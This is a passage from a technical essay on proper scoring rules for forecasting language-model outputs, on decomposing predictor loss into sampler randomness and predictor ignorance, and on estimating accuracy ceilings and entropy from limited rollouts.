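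The Brier score is safer than the log score when some recorded outcomes may be wrong. Suppose a model almost never refuses, but the software that labels its answers mistakes 1% of them for refusals. If a forecaster correctly gives refusal a probability of 0.0001, those labels add an average of 0.13 bits per run to the forecaster's log loss. That could easily exceed the real difference between two good probes. The same labels add at most 0.02 to the Brier score.

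### What a better score is worth to a decision-maker

Many people who use a forecast act if the probability passes some threshold. Suppose an operator can pay $1 for a person to review an AI agent's next action, and a harmful action costs $100 if nobody reviews it. If reviewers always catch the harm, a review is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1%.

If the true probability is 2%, a forecast of 0.5% leads the operator to skip the review, for an expected cost of $2 instead of $1. A forecast of 30% is much further from the truth, but it leads the operator to do the review, which is the right decision. The forecast of 0.5% still does better on both proper scores. Its divergence is 0.0005 on the Brier score and 0.02 bits on the log score, compared with 0.16 and 0.40 bits for the forecast of 30%. An operator with one fixed threshold should therefore compare predictors by the cost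 of the decisions they lead to at that threshold.

But often the threshold is unknown when someone builds the predictor, or varies from user to user. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) introduced a method for comparing forecasters that covers this case, and proved that the method includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two actions.

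The connection is easiest to see for one threshold t. Choose the units so that acting needlessly costs t and failing to act when it was necessary costs 1 − t. If the true probability is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)t and not acting has an expected cost of p(1 − t). The difference is t − p, so the wrong decision costs |p − t| more than the right one. A forecast r leads to the wrong decision only if the threshold lies between r and p. Adding up over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) for how often each one comes up and how much is at stake, gives

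divergence = ∫ |p − t| w(t) dt, taken between r and p

Each proper score for yes/no outcomes corresponds to a choice of weights on thresholds. Levinstein works through the common ones. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, so it suits someone who has no idea which threshold will apply. The log score gives a threshold t the weight 1 / (t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 50%. A score is strictly proper if every range of thresholds, however short, has some weight.

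The weights can be used to calculate how much money a better forecast saves. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the costs of the two possible mistakes add up to $100, then the average loss per decision is $25 times the Brier score. A probe that lowers the Brier score by 0.04 therefore saves $1 per decision. For an operator whose thresholds are all near 1%, the same improvement might save much more or nothing.

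### Rare outcomes

Some of the behaviours that developers most want to forecast are very rare. A forecaster who always says "no" will nearly always be right about them, but the forecasts will be useless as warnings. A valuable forecast would distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, and accuracy doesn't measure that.

The Brier score isn't much better. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster predicts 1 in 100,000. The divergence is 0.000002, about a thousandth of the score floor and a hundredth of the divergence from forecasting 51% on another prompt where the truth is 50%. In an average over many prompts, trivial errors about common outcomes will therefore outweigh a hundredfold error about a rare one.

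The log score penalizes the hundredfold underestimate by 0.0052 bits, which is nearly half of the floor and 18 times the penalty for the slip from 50% to 51%. It penalizes overestimates less. The penalty for forecasting 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100,000 is only 0.0014 bits. This asymmetry suits a warning system, in which a missed danger is usually worse than a false alarm.

For still rarer outcomes, even the log score becomes less sensitive to errors, because the expected penalty for a hundredfold underestimate shrinks in proportion to the true probability. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran into this problem when estimating how often a random input would make a small language model produce a particular token. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so the randomness came from the inputs rather than the sampler,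 but the scoring problem is the same.

They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few to expect the token to appear even once. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's activations or logits, though the better of the extrapolation methods clearly beat a constant guess. The models had between one and four layers, so these results are a poor guide to how well such methods would work on current systems.

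The scoring rule carries over more easily. For a true probability p and an estimate r, the loss was

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1

This is the Itakura–Saito divergence, which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. The penalty is 94.4 for a hundredfold underestimate and 3.6 for a hundredfold overestimate, whether the true probability is one in 1,000 or one in a billion. The divergence weights each threshold t by 1/t², which grows even more steeply than the log score's weight as t approaches zero. Wu and Hilton also tried the squared difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which isn't a proper score but gave much the same results.

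The Itakura–Saito loss works well when the true probability is known. A matching rule can score single outcomes. If the forecast probability is r, the loss is 1/r + ln r when the event happens and ln r when it does not. But a single event that happened after a forecast of 1 in 100,000 would add almost 100,000 to the total, and the average would depend almost entirely on a few runs. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton had to adjust their methods' outputs.

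The precision a forecast needs depends on how often someone will rely on it. Levinstein observes that a homeowner would insure very differently against a fire with a probability of 1 in 100 and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but would treat 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million as the same. A company that runs a model a billion times needs to distinguish the last two probabilities, because the first would mean about 1,000 harmful outputs and the second about 100.

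No score can make up for having too few runs. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will contain no cases, and then a forecast of 1 in 100,000 will score better than the true rate on any sensible measure. Getting ten cases takes about 10,000 runs on average. The runs can come from many different prompts, as long as the forecaster gives a probability for each.

### Outcomes that are numbers or vectors

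The log and Brier scores treat outcomes as unordered labels. If a model makes four tool calls, a forecast that it would certainly make three scores as badly as a forecast that it would certainly make 50. The energy score takes distance into account, and it works for several numbers at once, such as the number of tool calls and the number of files an agent changes. For a forecast distribution F and an observed outcome y, it is

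energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from F, the bars mean straight-line distance, and E means the average. Gneiting and Raftery introduced the score in a more general form, which raises the distances to a power between 0 and 2, and showed that it is strictly proper as long as the average distances are finite.

Suppose half of an agent's runs make no tool calls and change no files, while the other half make three calls and change four files. The two outcomes, (0, 0) and (3, 4), are a distance of 5 apart. If a forecast gives each a probability of one half, its average distance from the actual outcome is 2.5 on every run. The average distance between two independent draws from the forecast is also 2.5. The energy score subtracts half of the second average from the first, which gives 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25. A forecaster who is certain of the midpoint, (1.5,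 2), scores 2.5 on every run. A forecaster who is certain of (3, 4) scores 0 on half of the runs and 5 on the other half, which also averages 2.5.

The second term makes the score proper. Without it, all three forecasts would have tied at 2.5, and if (3, 4) had been even slightly more likely than (0, 0), putting all the probability on (3, 4) would have scored best. For unordered labels, where every two different outcomes are equally far apart, the energy score is the Brier score multiplied by a constant.

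The energy score is convenient when the forecaster can produce samples but not probabilities, for example when a small model imitates a larger one. A researcher can replace both averages in the score with averages over the forecaster's samples, leaving out the distance from each sample to itself. If the forecast covers both an answer's length in tokens and its number of tool calls, the length will dominate the distance unless the researcher rescales it.

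Waghmare and Ziegel note that the energy score is not very sensitive to correlations, such as whether runs with many tool calls also change many files. They also note that no proper score can guarantee that a forecast has the right tail. For any distribution of a numerical outcome, another distribution has an almost equally good expected score but quite different extremes. A forecast of answer lengths could therefore score almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about how often a model writes more than 100,000 tokens. If that matters, it is better to score "more than 100,000 tokens" separately as a rare yes/no outcome.

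### Several rollouts, or the distribution itself

A proper score needs only one rollout per prompt. The score on a single prompt depends mostly on chance, but the average over many prompts approaches the expected loss, and the better forecaster has the lower average loss. If the aim is only to compare two predictors, and new prompts are as easy to get as new rollouts, it is usually best to use a different prompt for every rollout. Repeating a prompt reduces sampling noise but not the variation between prompts.

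When there are several rollouts for each prompt, the simplest approach is to score the forecast against each one and take the average. For the Brier score, this gives

average Brier score = (1 − Σ fᵢ²) + Σ (fᵢ − rᵢ)²

where fᵢ is the share of rollouts that ended in outcome i. Only the second part depends on the forecast, so ranking predictors by their squared distance from the observed shares gives the same order as ranking them by their average Brier scores. The log score has the same property, with the divergence in place of the squared distance.

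However, the observed shares are only estimates of the true probabilities. Suppose eight runs of the A/B/C question give A five times, B twice and C once. A forecast matching those shares would have an average log score of 1.299 bits on these runs, better than the 1.317 bits for the true probabilities. Even a forecast of the true probabilities has an expected squared distance of 0.46/n from the shares in n runs, or 0.0575 for eight runs, so a distance of that size is not evidence that a predictor is wrong.

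Two shortcuts make a sound comparison improper. The first is to replace the rollouts with their majority answer before scoring. Because A is nearly always the majority answer over 25 runs of the A/B/C question, the best forecast of that answer is close to 0.98/0.01/0.01. The overconfident forecaster would therefore beat the exact one, and a probe trained on such labels would learn to be overconfident. The second is to score by the absolute difference between the forecast and the observed share. With eight runs, an outcome with a 5% probability fails to appear about two-thirds of the time, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error. Zero is also the best forecast under this score for any other outcome with a probability below about 8%.

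Scores from different sets of prompts are not directly comparable, because some prompts are easier to forecast than others. Weather forecasters have the same problem with seasons and places, and Gneiting and Raftery describe their usual answer, the skill score. It measures how far a forecast has moved from a simple reference forecast towards an ideal one:

skill = (reference loss − forecast loss) / (reference loss − ideal loss)

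Skill scores normally use perfect foresight, with a loss of zero, as the ideal. With the uniform forecast as the reference, the exact forecaster of the A/B/C question has a skill of only (1.585 − 1.157) / 1.585 = 27% on the log score, although no predictor without access to the random draw could do better. Using the score floor as the ideal loss would raise that to 100%. Skill scores are also improper in general, even when built on a proper score, although for the Brier score the problem becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

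For a single-token answer, a researcher with access to the model can calculate the divergence directly, without rollouts or sampling error. Under the log score, the divergence is 0.857 bits for the overconfident forecaster, twice that of the uniform forecaster. By comparison, the exact forecaster's average log score over 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.10 bits.

More measures can be used when the true distribution is known. Absolute error is safe when the forecast is compared with the true probability instead of a single outcome, because it is then lowest when the forecast is right. The total variation distance is 0.28 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.37 for the uniform one. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that this distance does not correspond to any proper score. Researchers who have only sampled outcomes therefore cannot rank forecasters by total variation the way they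 can with the log and Brier scores, by scoring each outcome and averaging.

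## How can the predictor's ignorance be separated from the sampler's randomness?

A predictor's expected log score is above the floor whenever its forecast differs from the outcome distribution. The excess is the predictor's ignorance, which can arise in two ways. A probe may lack the information to tell apart prompts with different odds, or it may have the information but turn it into the wrong probabilities. Activations from more layers could supply missing information, but they would not correct a probe that is merely overconfident.

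### Three parts of the log loss

Suppose a predictor sees only a signal, such as the activations of one layer or a rough cue about the type of prompt. Three probabilities matter for the outcome that occurs:

- p is its true probability, given the model, the prefix and the settings.
- c is the probability that the best forecast from the signal alone would give it. This is the average of p over all prompts that produce the same signal.
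- r is the probability that the predictor states.

Since 1/r = (1/p) × (p/c) × (c/r), the logarithm splits into three pieces. Averaging over prompts and runs gives

expected log loss = average of log₂(1/p) + average of log₂(p/c) + average of log₂(c/r)

The average of log₂(1/p) is the sampler's entropy, which is the score floor. It is the same for every predictor.

The missing information is the average of log₂(p/c), which is the divergence between the true distribution and the best forecast from the signal. It equals the number of bits that a predictor who already has the signal would gain from full knowledge of the model and prefix.

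The average of log₂(c/r) is the misuse of the signal. Outcomes occur with frequencies c among prompts that share a signal, so this average is the divergence between the best forecast, c, and the stated one, r. Like the missing information, it can't be negative.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves that the same split holds for every proper score, with that score's own entropy and divergence replacing the logarithmic ones.

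In the earlier example, the two types of prompt are equally common, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 on the first type and 0.1 on the second. Suppose a cue identifies the type correctly 80% of the time. When the cue indicates the first type, the best forecast for "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. When it indicates the second type, the best forecast is 0.26.

| Predictor | Sampler's entropy | Missing information | Misuse | Expected loss (bits) | Accuracy |
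|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information, states 50% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 1.000 | 50% |
| Has the cue, states 74% or 26% | 0.469 | 0.358 | 0 | 0.827 | 74% |
| Has the cue, states 90% or 10% | 0.469 | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.976 | 74% |
| Knows the type, states 99% or 1% | 0.469 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.677 | 90% |
| Knows the type, states 90% or 10% | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 90% |

A predictor that treats the cue as always right predicts a probability of 90% or 10%. It is right 74% of the time, but its loss of 0.976 bits is barely lower than that of a predictor with no information.

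### What reduces each part

Misuse is the sum of miscalibration and information in the probe's input that its forecasts don't use, and the two need different remedies. For example, a probe might forecast 50% on every prompt even though its input reveals the type. Because half of all answers are "yes", the probe is perfectly calibrated, but it still loses 0.531 bits more than it should. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use this example to show that calibration is compatible with a severe loss of information.

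A researcher can correct miscalibration by recording how often each stated probability comes true on a separate set of runs, then replacing the stated probability with that frequency. The 99% prediction would become 90%. Recovering discarded information requires a better probe, perhaps a larger one or one trained on more data. Supplying missing information requires more inputs, such as further layers or token positions. Improving the predictor cannot reduce the sampler's entropy, which falls only if someone changes the model or its settings, or lets the predictor see part of what the sampler has drawn.

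In simulations where the true probabilities were known, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration brought miscalibration close to zero but left the loss of information almost unchanged. Adding a second input variable reduced the loss of information, and rounding the forecasts to coarse steps increased it. Recalibration was less dependable on a real dataset of loan applicants. It cut the log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised that of a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) from 0.52 to 0.63. The recalibration rule has to be learned from limited data, and a poor rule can make the forecasts worse.

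Combining predictors can also introduce misuse. In another of their examples, two perfectly calibrated probes independently give forecasts of 25% or 75%. When both forecasts are 25% the event never happens, when both are 75% it always happens, and when they differ it happens half the time. Averaging the forecasts lowers the expected log loss from 0.811 bits for either probe alone to 0.708 bits. Using both forecasts properly would lower it to 0.5 bits, so misuse accounts for 0.208 bits of the average's loss.

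More training data reduces the predictor's ignorance only if it bears on what the predictor doesn't know. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case where a hidden fact affects outcomes only in a region from which no training data comes. For a language model, the hidden fact might be how it treats requests in French, when a researcher has collected runs only in English. Suppose the model refuses a French request with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and the English runs give no hint as to which. The predictor's ignorance about a French request is then 0.531 bits, whether the researcher has collected a thousand English runs or a million. A single French run would cut it to 0.211 bits, and a second to 0.120.

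Agreement among probes does not prove that their ignorance is small. With enough training, probes without access to the prompt type will all predict 50%, so they agree perfectly even though each lacks 0.531 bits of information. Young proves that disagreement within an ensemble of networks can vanish in this way. In one experiment, it fell by three orders of magnitude while the true ignorance stayed the same.

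The best use of a signal depends on the mix of prompts. If 90% of prompts were of the first type, a cue indicating the second type would be wrong 69% of the time. The chance of a "yes" after that cue would be 65%, so the previously ideal forecast of 26% would be much too low, even though the sampler's entropy on each prompt would not change.

The split also counts a failure to do a very long calculation as "misuse". In Han, Kim and Jeon's logic puzzles, the text of a puzzle almost completely determines the model's answer. A predictor that has the text and the model's weights therefore has almost all the information it needs, and the split counts nearly all of its excess loss as misuse, even if a better forecast would require working through the whole puzzle. For a small probe, it may be more useful to ask how well the best probe of the same size could do. Any misuse that remained even for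 that best probe would be a limitation of that kind of probe, which training could not remove.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Weather forecasters divide their scores in a similar way, but from a different starting point. Allan Murphy's formula of 1973 splits the average Brier score of yes/no forecasts into

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition by comparing three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, the same forecasts after recalibration, and the base rate (the overall share of "yes" outcomes) repeated every time. Reliability is the amount by which recalibration would improve the score, so a large value is bad despite the name. Resolution is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate's score.

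Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extended the formula to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. On the log score, the "uncertainty" is the entropy of the base rate. It is one bit for all five predictors in the table because half the answers are "yes". Resolution is zero for the predictor with no information, 0.173 bits for the two with the cue and 0.531 bits for the two with the type. For the predictor that overweights the cue, the formula gives 0.149 − 0.173 + 1 = 0.976 bits, the same loss as before.

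The base-rate entropy of one bit exceeds the sampler's entropy of 0.469 bits by 0.531 bits. This difference comes from variation between prompts, which a good predictor can learn to recognise. A model that always answered "yes" on half of the prompts and always "no" on the rest would have no randomness, yet the "uncertainty" in Murphy's formula would still be one bit, so that term is not a limit on prediction. The base-rate entropy equals the sampler's entropy only if every prompt has the same outcome distribution.

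The "uncertainty" term also depends on which simple forecast serves as the baseline. Siegert applied the decomposition to forecasts of European summer temperatures, using the one-dimensional energy score. The uncertainty was 0.215 kelvin when the baseline was the long-run distribution of temperatures and 0.179 kelvin when it was a forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, although the weather and the forecasts under test were the same.

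Bröcker also worked out when better information leads to a better score. A forecaster who could imitate another by adding random noise to their own forecasts has at least as much resolution as the other. But poor reliability can cancel that advantage. A predictor that knows the type of prompt and states 99.9% or 0.1% loses 0.998 bits, while the predictor that has only the weak cue and uses it well loses 0.827 bits, even though it is right less often.

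### A predictable model can be wrong

Calling a language model "uncertain" can mean that an observer cannot predict its output, or that the model has not learned the correct answer to a question about the world. Suppose a model outputs Sydney every time it is asked for the capital of Australia. The sampler's entropy is zero, and anyone who has seen a few runs can forecast the next one, but the answer is wrong because the capital is Canberra. When asked to pick heads or tails, the same model might give each answer half the time, even though there is no correct answer to learn.

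In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) warn against using a model's own uncertainty to measure how well it predicts. They distinguish that uncertainty from both the model's performance against an outside source of truth and the variability of that source. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 0.99 and Canberra 0.01. The entropy of its output is only 0.08 bits, but its log score as a forecast of the true answer, Canberra, is 6.64 bits. Because the true answer never varies, all 6.64 bits come from the model's error.

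Machine learning research often splits uncertainty in another way, by separating out uncertainty about the model's parameters (its weights). *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the entropy of a prediction is the average entropy given the parameters plus the information that the parameters carry about the prediction. Suppose two sets of weights fit the training data equally well, but one answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The total entropy is one bit, of which 0.531 bits come from not knowing which weights are right. A deployed model has one particular set of weights, so an observer who knows which set it is faces only the 0.469 bits from the sampler.

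The entropy of the output also does not show why a model is uncertain. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) describes a small language model trained on two kinds of artificial question. Some had randomly chosen answers that stayed fixed, so the model could memorise them, while the rest had answers chosen afresh each time. When the prompt included an example of the same question with an answer, the model changed its prediction only for the fixed questions. Without such an example, an ideal model that had never seen a fixed question would give both possible answers equal probability, as it would for a question whose answer is chosen afresh each time. An observer forecasting its output would face one bit of randomness in both cases.

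### The dispute over "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Many researchers would call the sampler's randomness aleatoric uncertainty and the predictor's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible. *JUCAL* (2026) explains, in discussing classifiers, that on this view someone who knew the exact probabilities would have no epistemic uncertainty left, even if several outcomes were possible.

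Critics object that "reducible" means little until someone specifies how the uncertainty would be reduced. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, observe that engineers call an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it and aleatory if they do not. A die roll is random in a model that ignores how the die was thrown, but a model detailed enough to track the die's motion can predict the result. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) therefore calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for dice but not for fundamental physics, where a theory can have randomness built into it.

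Different definitions of epistemic uncertainty can also give opposite answers. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has concluded that an event is either certain or impossible, without knowing which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if defined as the number of possibilities left, since there are only two. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which are supposed to be separate, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

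Whether uncertainty counts as reducible can change in a conversation. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the uncertainty looks irreducible because nothing in the question settles the answer, but a chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means. Young uses a similar difficulty to prove that the standard formula and the usual definition cannot both be right. In the case with the hidden fact, the formula classes the predictor's ignorance as epistemic, although no amount of further data from the same source reduces it.

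Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction. They argue that it is often unclear and often irrelevant in practice, and that researchers who draw it compute the underlying probabilities in the same way for both kinds of uncertainty. Their framework treats the wording of the prompt, the model's output and a reader's interpretation of that output as three stages of one random process, represented as a single tree of token sequences. An analyst chooses a "filter" to select the part of the tree to study, for instance all complete outputs that follow one exact prompt. The analyst also chooses an "objective" to specify which sequences count as equivalent, for instance all answers with the same meaning. With the filter and objective in these examples, the framework describes an outcome distribution in the sense used here.

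The framework requires analysts to state what they hold fixed and what they let vary, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the two types of prompt are two wordings of one request. The entropy is 0.469 bits if the analyst fixes the wording and 1 bit if the analyst lets it vary. The additional 0.531 bits look like chance to someone who cannot see the prompt, but someone with access to the prompt could have avoided that uncertainty by reading it.

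### Is the line exact for a sampled model?

A defender of the distinction could reply that language models avoid most of these problems. The software calculates the probabilities and then draws from them using a number that is independent of that calculation, so nobody has to decide how finely to model the source of randomness, as they would with a die. Once a researcher lists what the predictor may use, such as the weights, prefix and decoding settings but not the seed, the sampler's entropy has a definite value.

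The reply is right about a single model completing a fixed prefix, provided that the list of what the predictor has is complete. But the line between ignorance and randomness still depends on what is on the list. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that the "irreducible" part is relative to what is observable, and adding the seed to the list would reduce it to zero. The list is still useful because asking what the predictor has is more precise than asking what might be reducible.

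The list must leave out anything that depends on the draw. Young gives an example with two independent fair bits, one a hidden fact and the other the answer to be predicted. Knowing the hidden fact does not help to predict the answer, so the whole bit of uncertainty counts as chance. Suppose a sensor then reports whether the two bits match. The report alone does not help either, but the report and the hidden fact together determine the answer, so the same bit of uncertainty now counts as ignorance. This happens only because the report depends on the answer. With a language model, such a report could exist only after the sampler had acted, so restricting the list to what exists before the draw excludes it.

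Randomness can also come from outside the sampler. If a second language model labels each answer as "yes" or "no" and gets 10% of the labels wrong at random, a prompt with a 90% chance of a "yes" will have a "yes" recorded only 82% of the time. The entropy of the recorded outcome is 0.680 bits instead of 0.469. No predictor that works before the labelling can remove the additional 0.211 bits, but they come from the labeller, not the sampler under study. The same problem arises when a provider sends requests at random to different versions of a model. In such cases, a researcher can keep the distinction between ignorance and randomness exact by stating which random draws count as part of the system.

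That remedy fails when the outcome depends on the outside world. An AI agent may read a web page that changes from day to day, or wait for a reply from a person. The model's weights and prefix determine what the agent will do given each possible page or reply, but not how likely each page or reply is. No software has calculated those probabilities, so a forecaster has to model them, and people can again disagree about where to stop refining that model. The sampler's entropy is still exact for each stretch of text the agent writes between outside inputs.

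## How can the ceiling be estimated from a limited number of samples?

The share of the most common outcome among sampled rollouts overestimates the accuracy ceiling on average, and the excess can be large with five or ten rollouts per prompt.

### Why the largest share is too large

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, so that the ceiling is 50%. There are 32 equally likely sequences of five answers. Of these, 20 split three to two, 10 split four to one and 2 are unanimous, so the average share of the more common answer is

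(20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1) / 32 ≈ 0.69

The share of the most common answer in a small sample overestimates the ceiling. If a model picks between two answers at random, the true ceiling is 50%, but this share averages 69% in five rollouts and 62% in ten. The overestimate is larger when there are more options. With four equally likely answers, the share in five rollouts averages 50%, twice the true ceiling of 25%.

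Each outcome's share is correct on average, but the outcome that comes out on top has usually had some luck. Taking the largest share counts that luck as predictability. The error is smaller when one outcome is well ahead, because luck then rarely changes which outcome wins:

| Rollouts per prompt | True ceiling 50% | True ceiling 70% | True ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
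| 5 | 69% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 62% | 71% | 90% |
| 100 | 54% | 70% | 90% |

(The figures are average largest shares for yes/no outcomes.)

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved how fast this error shrinks for yes/no labels. If the probability of a "yes" is q and there are m labels per item, the estimated ceiling is too high on average by at most the smaller of

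q(1 − q) / (m |2q − 1|) and √(π / 2m)

Ten times as many labels cut the bound to a tenth well away from 50/50, where the first expression applies, but only to about a third close to 50/50, where the second applies. For 10,000 images with about 50 human labels each, an earlier bound from *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) allowed an error of 0.557, which would make the estimate worthless. Ushio and colleagues reduced this to 0.00276 by using the fact that an existing classifier was wrong on only 0.05% of the images.

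The error does not average out over more prompts, because it has the same sign on every prompt. A thousand coin-flip prompts with five rollouts each will give an estimate very close to 69%, with a narrow confidence interval, even though the true ceiling is 50%.

The entropy of the observed shares errs in the same direction, making the model look more predictable than it is. For K possible outcomes and n rollouts, it is too low by about

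(K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits

Ten rollouts of a fair yes/no choice have an average observed entropy of 0.92 bits instead of 1. With four outcomes, the shortfall is about 0.22 bits. A simple correction adds this amount back, but it is only reliable when there are enough rollouts for most outcomes to appear several times. A single rollout always has an observed entropy of zero, whatever the model.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and found that entropies estimated from ten samples were too low on average. They grouped answers by meaning and treated an estimate from 100 samples as the truth. Their correction uses a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed from the number seen only once. If ten samples produce four different answers and two of them appear once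 each, the classic estimate of the total number of answers is 4 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 5. McCabe and colleagues combined this with a measure of how similar the answers were in meaning, then adjusted the entropy to allow for unseen answers. This reduced the error for every model on all four sets of questions. On a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from between 1.64 and 2.04 to between 0.69 and 0.83.

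Unanimous rollouts deserve particular care. *REIN* (2026) gives the upper limit on the probability of an outcome that has not appeared in n rollouts:

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. After ten identical answers, the chance of a different answer could still be as high as 26%, so the ceiling could be as low as 74%. After 100 identical answers, the limit is 3%.

### Choose on one half, score on the other

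The luck in the largest share comes from using the same rollouts to choose the favourite and to measure how often it occurs. A researcher can avoid this by splitting the rollouts:

1. Divide each prompt's rollouts at random into two halves.
2. Find the most common outcome in the first half, breaking ties at random.
3. Record how often that outcome occurs in the second half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average over prompts and several random splits.

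The second half of the samples is independent of the choice of guess, so it gives an unbiased estimate of that guess's accuracy. No guess can beat the ceiling, so the estimate is never too high on average. For the fair yes/no choice, it averages exactly 50%.

The split-half estimate can be too low, because the most common output in the first half is sometimes not the most likely one. If two outputs have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, five rollouts pick the right one 83.7% of the time, and the estimate averages 0.837 × 0.7 + 0.163 × 0.3 ≈ 63%. Choosing on nine rollouts and scoring on the tenth, with each rollout held out in turn, raises the average to 66%. The share of the most common output among all ten rollouts averages 71%. Held-out scoring errs low and this share errs high, so the true ceiling of 70% lies between their averages. When the two results are close and there are many prompts,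 there are probably enough rollouts.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew about 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Bahuguna then measured how accurate majority voting could be with the best number of answers for each question. An "oracle" that used the correct answers to choose this number from seven options between 1 and 64 reached 48.6% accuracy for a Qwen model and 44.0% for a Llama model, compared with 34.2% and 27.3% for single answers.

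This ceiling applies to a voting strategy, not forecasts, but it has the same flaw because the oracle chose the best option on the same samples that scored it. Bahuguna repeated the exercise with 500 random splits into halves of 32, leaving out the 64-answer option because there were no spare samples to test it on. The oracle's accuracy fell by 2.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. In a separate check at a pool size of 32, which included voting over the whole pool, the overstatement was 4 to 5 points. The available gain was therefore probably 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama, instead of 14 and 17.

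The interval around the Qwen oracle's own accuracy was about 5.5 points either way, but the interval for the 2.2-point drop ran only from 1.6 to 3.0 points, because both versions used the same questions and most of the uncertainty cancelled. The gap between a predictor and its ceiling should likewise have its own interval, calculated from the differences on individual prompts.

### Count the pairs that agree

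The Brier floor is easier to estimate than the accuracy ceiling, because it equals the probability that two independent runs give different outcomes. If outcome i occurs cᵢ times in n rollouts, the share of pairs that agree is

agreement = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

With at least two runs, one minus the share of pairs of runs that agree gives the correct floor on average. Suppose eight runs of the A/B/C question (true probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) give A six times and B and C once each. Fifteen of the 28 pairs agree, so the estimated floor is 13/28 ≈ 0.464, close to the true 0.46. Treating the observed shares as the true probabilities would give only 0.406.

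No formula gives an unbiased estimate of the accuracy ceiling or the entropy from a fixed number of rollouts. The average value of any quantity calculated from n rollouts is a polynomial in the outcome probabilities. The sum of squared probabilities is a polynomial, but the entropy and the largest probability, which is the accuracy ceiling, are not.

Agreement does put limits on the accuracy ceiling. Copying another run can't beat the best guess, so the ceiling is at least the average agreement. It is also at most the square root of the average agreement, because the square of the largest probability is one of the terms in the sum of squares. For the A/B/C question, agreement is 0.54, which puts the ceiling between 54% and 73%. For yes/no outcomes, the upper limit is tighter:

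agreement ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

These limits need only two rollouts per prompt, if there are enough prompts to measure the average agreement well. But two rollouts cannot narrow the range further. For example, in one set of prompts, a quarter always give "yes", a quarter always give "no" and half are coin flips. In another set, half of the prompts give "yes" with probability 0.854 and half with probability 0.146. Both sets have 75% agreement and the same mix of double "yes", double "no" and split results, but the ceiling is 75% for the first set and 85% for the second. Because both sets are symmetrical between "yes" and "no", a third rollout per prompt would not distinguish them, but a fourth would.

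### Use the probabilities the model has already computed

A researcher can use the model's next-token probabilities to estimate the entropy of whole texts without bias, even from a single rollout. The surprise of a text is the sum of log₂(1/p) over its tokens, where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. The average surprise of the sampled texts is the estimate of the entropy. The probabilities must be the ones the sampler used, after applying temperature and top-p.

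The estimate can still be noisy, since some texts are much more surprising than others. A common improvement replaces the surprise of each sampled token with the entropy of the model's full next-token distribution at that position. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses this to estimate entropy over the next several tokens, and reports that two to four rollouts are enough for a stable result. Re and colleagues tested this on entropy and several related measures. It reduced the variance in every configuration tested, in the best case by as much as taking 17 times as many samples would have.

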